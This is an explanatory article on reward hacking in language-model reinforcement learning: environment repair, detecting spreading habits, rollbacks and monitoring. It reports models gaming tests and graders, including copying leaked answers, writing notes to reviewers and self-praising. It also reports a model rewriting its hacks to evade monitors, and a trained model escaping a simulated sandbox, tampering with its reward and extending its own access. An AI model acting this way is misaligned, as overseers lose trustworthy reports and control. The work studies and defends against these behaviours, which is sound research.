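Running the reference would have caught all 14 errors in the first run. It can't catch a test that blocks nothing, so 38% of the approvals were wrong even with the reference check. In the run without the check, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. These samples are small, and newer models may write better tests. In a later audit of recorded training attempts, Rajan's system produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

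Lu and colleagues avoid many of the bugs in generated tests by having a model propose only the inputs. They run the reference solution on those inputs and use its outputs as the expected results. The reference then passes the new test, but the test may still require an accidental detail of the reference, such as the error for 29 February 1900.

To find such details, the developer needs honest solutions that differ from the reference. If a new test would reject 20% of honest solutions, replaying one random solution has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, while replaying ten has an 89% chance. The MiMo developers collect four attempts per task and have an auditing agent judge each solution independently of the tests. If the agent considers a solution correct even though it failed the tests, the tests may be too strict. The developers then revise or remove any test that requires something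 not in the instructions.

These replays also help when the original flag was wrong. In two runs, the detector used by Lu and colleagues wrongly flagged valid solutions as hacks and started 448 repairs, but the checks rejected all of those repairs. A repair must make the supposed hack fail while the reference still passes, but a fair test should accept both if the supposed hack is a correct solution.

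This protection depends on all correct solutions getting the same test results, which isn't always the case. If the monitor wrongly flagged the honest repair that returns an empty value, that repair would fail the new test for 29 February 1900 and the reference would pass. The system would then accept the test, making the task unfair.

### Which version of the task earned the reward?

A repair during a run creates two versions of the task, and the trainer has to keep their results separate. The table gives a rule for each problem this causes. Rules marked "Inference" follow from how training works, but the named sources don't document them as practices.

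| Problem | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of the old version are still in progress | Record the version when a rollout starts, grade it on that version, and use the repaired one only for rollouts that start later | Lu and colleagues activate repairs at a later training step; applying this to long rollouts is inference |
| One group contains both versions | Compare only rollouts of the same version | *IQuest-Q1* |
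| Stored rewards came from the faulty version | Regrade the submissions if only the grader changed; otherwise audit the trajectories | *MiMo-V2.6* corrects the rewards of confirmed hacks; regrading is inference |
| Other tasks have the same flaw | Look for the cause in every task, and test the repair separately on each | Lu and colleagues |

The environment's version has to cover everything that could change the result, including the files, tools, network rules, tests and any model used for grading. Lu and colleagues used tasks that each took a single answer, so few rollouts could start under one version and finish under another. In an asynchronous run such as MiMo's, one rollout can span several updates, so a repair can easily arrive before the rollout finishes.

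Whether to let the old rollouts finish depends on the flaw, though this is also an inference. If the date library's history contains the fix, agents can still earn their reward without copying it, so the developer can let the rollouts finish and check them for copying. If the old task is impossible, finishing the rollouts wastes computation. If the flaw gives agents access to outside systems, the developer should stop the rollouts immediately.

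Mixing environment versions in one group of attempts can be as harmful as a bad grader. Suppose eight agents all repair the library correctly, but four are graded by an old test that wrongly rejects their work and four by the corrected test. The first four get an advantage of −1.00 and the others +1.00 for equally good work. *IQuest-Q1* avoids this by comparing repeated attempts using the same version of both the grader and the agent's software.

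The trainer could split the eight attempts into two groups of four, but smaller groups more often contain no passes. If an honest attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight has no pass 43% of the time and a group of four 66% of the time. Running the whole group again on the repaired version gives a better signal but takes more computation.

When the developer discovers the flaw, some finished rollouts may not yet have been used in a training update. If the only problem was a weak test, the trainer can run the corrected tests on the stored patches without rerunning the agents. If an agent copied a leaked answer, regrading won't help because its patch still passes. The trainer has to find the copying in the trajectory and drop the rollout or change its reward.

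Either way, the trainer must recalculate the advantages for the whole group. It should also discard the task's old pass rate, which may count successful hacks as passes. Otherwise, a trainer that selects tasks by difficulty might set the repaired task aside as too easy. Correcting a stored reward does not undo what the policy has already learned from it.

The developer also has to keep track of which hack each repair is meant to block. In Rajan's repair runs, a later experiment had overwritten the file of exploits, so the tests in three of his four runs targeted 20 exploits, 19 of which were the wrong ones. Another script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then ran the tests anyway, and neither mistake produced an error message.

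### Tasks with the same flaw

If a build script left later commits in the date library, it may have done the same in thousands of other repositories. If the developer repairs only the flagged task, agents can still learn the same hack from the others. The developer can have a program check each repository for commits made after its bug report, then repair every one that has them.

Each repaired copy still needs its own test, because some tasks may legitimately depend on the files that the repair removes. If, for example, 5,000 tasks share the flaw and a reference solution takes two minutes to run, the developer could check all of them in about 40 minutes with 256 sandboxes.

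Lu and colleagues automated this process. In one version, their system compared tasks by their file permissions and test structure. To measure similarity, it divided the number of features two tasks shared by the number that appeared in either, and it copied a repair if the result was at least 0.95. It accepted the copied repair only if the task's instructions and checks remained intact and the known good solutions still passed.

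In their main experiment, the researchers told the system which tasks belonged together. It wrote 11 repairs and copied them 341 times to close the loopholes in all 256 tasks. This took 0.49 GPU-hours, compared with 0.86 when it repaired each task separately. But the researchers had built the tasks in eight families of 32, with one type of loophole per family. A real collection of tasks is likely to be less uniform, so copying would probably save less compute.

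### Repair compared with penalties and dropping

The same experiment tests whether repair works better than changing the rewards. Lu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B for 160 steps of 256 rollouts each. Their detector looked for signs such as edited tests or forbidden file access. When it flagged a passing rollout, the rollout kept its reward, and a larger model tried to repair the task before a later step.

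The researchers did not change the reward, so the policy would gain nothing by hiding a hack. For the same reason, the detector did not use the policy's reasoning. If it had, loopholes that agents disclosed in their reasoning would have been repaired sooner than those they hid.

The table shows the average share of training rollouts in which the model hacked, and the share of 120 new tasks that the final model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts. The new tasks still had loopholes.

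| Response | Hacks during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Quarantine flagged tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalise flagged rollouts | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Drop flagged rollouts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training only, and copy the repairs | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, and copy the repairs | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Penalizing hacks or dropping them prevented almost as much hacking as repairing the environment did, but the policy learned less. The penalties also applied to correct solutions that were too slow to finish the detector's tests in time. Dropping hacks often left the policy with nothing to learn from on hard tasks. After a repair, honest attempts at those tasks could earn a reward without competing against hacks.

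The advantage of repairing during training, rather than only beforehand, is less certain. Repairs made beforehand closed the loopholes in 192 of the 256 tasks and kept hacking just as low. Live repair closed the loopholes in the other 64, and the final model solved five percentage points more of the new tasks. But the researchers ran each method only once, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two solve rates overlap widely (32.5–50.8% and 37.5–55.0%).

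Repairs didn't have to be immediate. The model solved 45.0% of the new tasks when repairs were delayed by 20 steps, and 39.2% when they were delayed by 50. Hacking stayed below 0.4% in both cases, partly because it didn't become common in the unprotected run until step 72. There would be less time for repairs if the model already knew how to hack.

Weak tests were harder to repair because the detector often missed the hacks. In a separate set of 32 tasks, the tests checked only two or three examples. One task was to find the largest value of a mathematical expression, and both public examples had the answer 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of a certain form, including numbers for which 1 was wrong.

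The repair model could write useful tests for 30 of these tasks, but during training the original detector triggered only one repair. The researchers then ran the passing solutions from each group on five new inputs. If the solutions disagreed, at least one was probably wrong, so the system investigated and added tests. This reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. Comparing solutions can miss an error they all share, though the system also checked some outputs directly against the instructions.

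All these tasks were in Python and required a single answer, so the results don't show how well live repair works when agents spend hours using tools. Leaving a hack's reward unchanged makes sense only if the developer can repair the task before the habit spreads. When the researchers started repairs from a checkpoint that already hacked in 88.3% of training rollouts, hacking on the repaired tasks fell to zero within two steps. But after 80 steps, the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks.

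### Audits after the repair

MiMo's developers kept looking for hacks during training by regularly auditing trajectories offline. They wanted to find weaknesses that the hacking agent had missed, so they could clean the environments further and restrict access to more sources of answers. The audits didn't stop hacks in progress.

A separate grading agent could stop training from rewarding a hack. It compared the finished attempts in a group, inspected the code and ran further tests. If it confirmed that an agent had relied on an outside or leaked answer, the trainer changed that attempt's reward to 0 and recalculated the group's advantages. With this correction, the logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both versions of the model.

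Each update used about 25,000 rollouts, so a share just under 2% would still mean nearly 500 detected hacks per update. The true number could be higher by an unknown amount, because the figure counts only detected hacks. The grading agent examined only groups with both passes and failures, and a subset of easier coding tasks used a different scoring method. When the agent returned an unusable result, the trainer kept the original advantages. The 2% figure also doesn't show how much of the low rate was due to the environment repairs.

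### Anthropic's month without changes

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them and filter out or repair the faulty ones. Automated reviews covered every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag. The company also found that misconfigurations in the software behind its environments had caused some runs to accidentally train on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic avoids such training because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

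In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and overhauled the whole system. Its engineers rebuilt the shared software and set a common specification for rewards and environments, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and fixed them. The company also rebuilt its review process.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged environments that made up over 10% of its production mix. Each had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run. Anthropic doesn't say how many environments it flagged, how many had each kind of problem, or how many passed recertification on the first attempt.

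The new process still depended on people judging the flags correctly, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed valid ones. Other flaws went undetected. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise.

Wrongly dismissed flags can leave more flawed environments in training than a good monitor misses. Suppose 100 environments are flawed and the monitor flags 90 of them. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of those flags, 18 flawed environments stay in training, along with the 10 that the monitor missed. To prevent this, a developer could require reviewers to try to reproduce the suspected hack in a fresh environment, and let them dismiss the flag only if the hack earns no reward or turns out to be a legitimate solution.

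## Hacks that spread across a training run, and when to roll it back

A reviewer can correctly dismiss every flag for a habit and still miss that the habit is spreading fast enough to be a problem. Suppose an agent repairs the date library honestly and adds the code comment "Note to the reviewer: all edge cases are handled." The comment does no harm. But if one rollout in 500 contains such a note on Monday and one in 20 does on Thursday, training is reinforcing something the developer never asked for. Only a comparison across rollouts would reveal this.

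### Counting by phrase and by family

A developer can look for spreading habits without knowing in advance what they are. A program counts how often each phrase or command appears in the latest rollouts, compares the counts with those from an earlier checkpoint, and lists the phrases and commands whose counts have grown most. Most will be harmless. For example, a policy that is getting better at repairing software will probably run tests more often. Someone still has to read a few examples of each and decide whether the habit helps with the task.

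For known hacks, it helps to count the monitor's flags separately for each family of similar tasks. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1% of rollouts and an update uses 25,000 rollouts, as in MiMo's training. That gives about 250 flags, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 16. If the rate triples in a family that supplies 400 rollouts, the flags there rise from 4 to 12. Eight extra flags are too few to stand out in the total, but a count of 12 or more in that family would occur by chance in only about one update in 1,100. A developer who tracks 1,000 families would still get almost one false alarm per update, so it makes sense to wait for a second high count in the same family before acting.

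After its security incidents, Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It found examples, but their rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the environments do not directly reward the behaviour. This inference holds only if the detector stays equally sensitive throughout training, and in one run by Wong and colleagues the classifier's sensitivity changed.

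### Reward that rises without quality

The broadest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while scores on separate tests stall. The start of this is hard to pinpoint in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL to make the starting point visible.

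In CHERRL, a language model scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A second judge looks for one planted bias, such as whether the answer praises itself, and adds a bonus:

reward = clean score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The average gap between the reward and the clean score is therefore half the share of answers that have the feature. Wang and colleagues count hacking as starting at the first step where this gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common starting step.

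They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, using four biases for each: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the hacking rate then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

The hacked models also learned less of what the training was supposed to teach. Each column in the table gives scores on a test of the skill being trained.

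| Model | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained with the clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge favoured particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Judge favoured self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bias left the model worse than when it started. But the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares answers, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some hacks happen to match that evaluator's preferences. A held-out test is therefore a poor check if its grader may share the training judge's weaknesses.

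*EvalStop* describes an automatic stopping rule for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors, using a reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. When a job's evaluation score has fallen *k* times in a row, the scheduler ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and gives the processors to someone else. The rule doesn't use the reward, which may still be rising.

A larger *k* reduces false alarms but delays detection. If quality has levelled off and the scores vary only by chance, the probability of seeing three consecutive declines at least once in 20 evaluations is about 47%, compared with about 2% for five. But if the developer evaluates the model every 20 steps, five declines take 100 steps, which is long enough for hacking to spread considerably in most of the CHERRL runs where the model hacked.

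In simulation, *EvalStop* caught 99% of the hacked jobs and ended 1.5% of the healthy ones. It cut wasted computation by 22% compared with a standard scheduler. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levels off, either ended 65% of healthy jobs or missed more than half of the hacked ones. No real model was trained in these tests, and a simulated hack may lower the evaluation score more reliably than a real one would. *EvalStop* would also miss the notes to the reviewer, which need not lower any score.

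### Why an unrewarded habit spreads

Once developers know that a habit is spreading, they need to find out what in the training is causing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to let developers address the root cause and use measurements to settle questions they now mostly debate in words. Apollo Research says it has verified the framework across several training setups and models.

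Separate work at Cambridge gives a simple formula for how a trait spreads. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the output, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability on average.

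Suppose 10% of rollouts contain a note to the reviewer, and an update multiplies the probability of those rollouts by 1.18 and of the others by 0.98. The covariance between containing a note and the multiplier is 0.10 × 1.18 − 0.10 = 0.018, so the share with notes rises to 11.8%. If every update has the same relative effect, the share reaches about 42% after ten updates. This can happen even if the notes earn no reward, as long as the agents that write them also tend to repair the library correctly.

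Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each shown with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The formula closely tracked this change across 100 updates. Copying was not purely a side effect, though, because a model that couldn't do the sum earned more by copying a suggestion that was right half the time than by guessing at random among four options.

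CHERRL's results fit the same explanation. Before any hacking began, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each biased feature went together with genuinely good answers. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers, and below 1 that it was less common. On the instruction-following tasks:

| Bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
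|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that already accompanied good work spread first. This is suggestive at best, because there were so few runs, but it gives developers a reason to check early which habits accompany success, including habits that look harmless.

A developer can do a rough version of this check with records that the trainer already keeps. For each group, they add up the advantages of the rollouts that have the trait and divide by the total number of rollouts in the group. If two of the three passes and one of the five failures in the original date library group contain a note, the result is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77) / 8 = +0.23, so this group pushes the policy towards writing notes. Ranking environments by this number would show which ones to inspect first. However, it measures only the direct push, so it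 would miss a habit that the model learned on one task and carried over to another.

The full formula is harder to apply to agents than to the arithmetic test, where each answer was a single letter. It requires the probability of each complete output under two checkpoints, and over tens of thousands of tokens, small differences multiply until a few rollouts dominate the estimate.

### Estimating a hack before it is common

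These methods need some rollouts that already show the hack. Prime Intellect found that a hack's initial frequency can help predict whether it will emerge, but that no frequency is low enough to be safe. Developers would therefore like to measure a hack that happens once in a million attempts without running millions of attempts.

The research group EleutherAI tried to do this with importance sampling, which draws examples from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for having done so. It made a second copy of the model, the donor, and trained it on cheating solutions with no reasoning attached. The donor then attempted the problems with reasoning, and the researchers gave the first few words of that reasoning to the original model, which continued from there. The estimated hack rate is the average over all attempts of

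hack × p / q

where *hack* is 1 if the attempt cheats and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model would have written that opening itself, and *q* is the probability that the donor would. Suppose every opening is 1,000 times less likely under the original model than under the donor, and 4% of the attempts cheat. The estimate is then 0.04 / 1,000, or one hack in 25,000 attempts.

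EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS-20b using coding problems whose graders each had a known weakness. It measured the true rate separately, from up to 64 ordinary attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
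| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The early estimates are about 60 to 100,000 times too low. At the rate measured at the first checkpoint, a run of 51,000 rollouts would contain about 15 hacks, but the estimate would lead a developer to expect none. A few samples carry so much weight that the later estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The formula gives the right answer on average if the donor can produce every opening that the original model can. The donor almost never produces the openings that matter, because it tends to start by reasoning about how to cheat, whereas most hacks early in training seem to be accidents. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 hacks followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 hacks at checkpoint 44. A monitor that looks for stated intentions to cheat would also miss such hacks early in training, when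 they are easiest to deal with.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints for each type of hack and used its slope to predict whether that hack's rate would ever exceed 10%. The predictions had an AUC of 0.90 at the first cutoff and 1.00 at a slightly later one. When Claude, rather than the donor, wrote the openings, the AUCs were 0.27 and 0.52.

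There were only 16 predictions, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on cheating. The test therefore mostly measured whether a model was being taught to cheat, which a developer would rarely need to estimate. EleutherAI also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and the problems contained hints about the weakness. It calls the results promising but inconclusive. Training the donor requires examples of the hack, so the method can't warn of kinds of hack that nobody has thought of.

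### How Anthropic monitored one run

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A review before training looked for hackable environments and for prompts that didn't match their rewards. During training, automated monitors read the rollouts and rated the severity of a problem partly by how often they flagged it.

Detecting a hack across a whole run is easier than detecting it in a single rollout. If a hack appears in 1% of an update's 25,000 rollouts and the monitor catches only one case in ten, the developer still gets 25 flags. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on a varied set of realistic reward hacks, the monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough for each to count as a severe problem.

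Some of the hacks the monitor missed are hard to tell from ordinary work. In one, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it, as with the self-praising answers in CHERRL. In others, the model completed only the part of the task that counted towards the grade. The monitor also ignored one hack because an inoculation prompt permitted it. Such prompts tell a model during training that a certain hack is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules.

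Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them less conspicuous. One attempt lowered the detection rate by between 1% and 60%, but no hack fell below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against these monitors. However, an error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward software in about 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to hide some of its reasoning.

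The monitors detected hacks that loosely resembled the reckless behaviour staff later saw when they used the model, such as extending its own access when something blocked it. But at the time, nobody could tell how the hacks would carry over to real use.

### Patching forward or rolling back

Repairing a task stops new rewards for a spreading hack but does not remove what the model has already learned. When Lu and colleagues repaired tasks for a model that already hacked habitually, it kept hacking on unrepaired ones. One possible reason, based on the advantage formula, is that training can't discourage a hack that no rollout contains. If a repair deletes the leaked fix, agents can no longer paste it in, so the hack disappears from the rollouts.

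A developer who patches forward therefore needs tasks where the bad behaviour is still possible but earns less reward than honest work. To address some of Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour, Anthropic added environments that tempted the model to gain extra privileges, destroy data during a cleanup or go beyond its instructions, and penalised it for doing so. In some of them, the transcript already contained the bad action, and the model had to admit it and avoid making things worse. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, so the model gained nothing by misbehaving more discreetly.

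The alternative is to return to an earlier checkpoint, which Anthropic did with the same model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training prompts that did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

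Neither habit did much damage in itself, but the notes were more worrying than they looked because they suggest that the model had begun writing for whoever might be grading it. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The notes are consistent with this, though they could also be a phrase the model repeated out of habit.

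To choose a checkpoint to roll back to, a developer can run the saved models on the same prompts and count how often each one shows the habit. But the habit starts growing long before it is easy to see. At the growth rate in the earlier example, notes to the reviewer would take about 25 updates to rise from 0.1% of rollouts to 10%. A developer who goes back only to the point where someone noticed the notes keeps most of that growth. The developer needs about 3,000 rollouts from each checkpoint to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at a rate of 0.1%.

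The choice also depends on how much training the rollback would discard. Let *D* be the days of training lost by going back, *U* the days of corrective training needed to patch forward, *r* the probability that the habit survives the correction, and *H* the cost in days if it does. Rolling back is cheaper when

D < U + r × H

If *U* is one day, *r* is 20% and *H* is 30 days (all invented figures), the right-hand side is seven days. A developer who catches the habit after three days should roll back, and one who catches it after three weeks should patch forward unless the habit is dangerous. Early detection therefore makes rolling back, the more thorough remedy, practical. Anthropic detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack only late in training, and it began building its training monitors with that model.

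The developer has to repair the environments in either case, or the resumed run may learn the same hack again. The discarded model has already learned the hack, so the developer can test the repairs by having it attempt the tasks again and seeing whether it still finds a way to cheat. GRAFT's removable neurons might make some rollbacks unnecessary, but *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) limits its claims to small models and simple monitors.

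Rolling training back three days did not fully remove reward hacking from Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic wrote that it had "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects.

### What a missed hack can cost

The case for discarding three days of training over some notes and disclaimers is the evidence that hacking can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier Anthropic study in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When the training described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but these wider effects disappeared. For this reason, Anthropic used inoculation prompts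 as a backup on Mythos Preview.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported training a much more capable, Opus-class model, comparable to its large commercial models, on 80 real training environments that the company knew were hackable. It then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some drawing on the break-in at Hugging Face and on an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Another language model produced the results of every command, so the trained model's actions could not reach a real system.

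The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity scenarios.

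The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. It is weaker evidence that hacking in particular caused it, because the earlier version had less reinforcement learning overall. A copy trained for just as long on well-designed environments would be a better comparison. The public models partly serve that purpose, since they were trained extensively on mixes that Anthropic had tried to clean up.

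Anthropic also selected the 80 environments because they were hackable, whereas ordinary training mixes hackable tasks with many sound ones. The experiment therefore shows that a lot of hacking can produce a dangerous model, but not how much hacking it takes. Training the same model on mixes with 1%, 5% and 20% hackable environments would help developers estimate how many they can safely miss.
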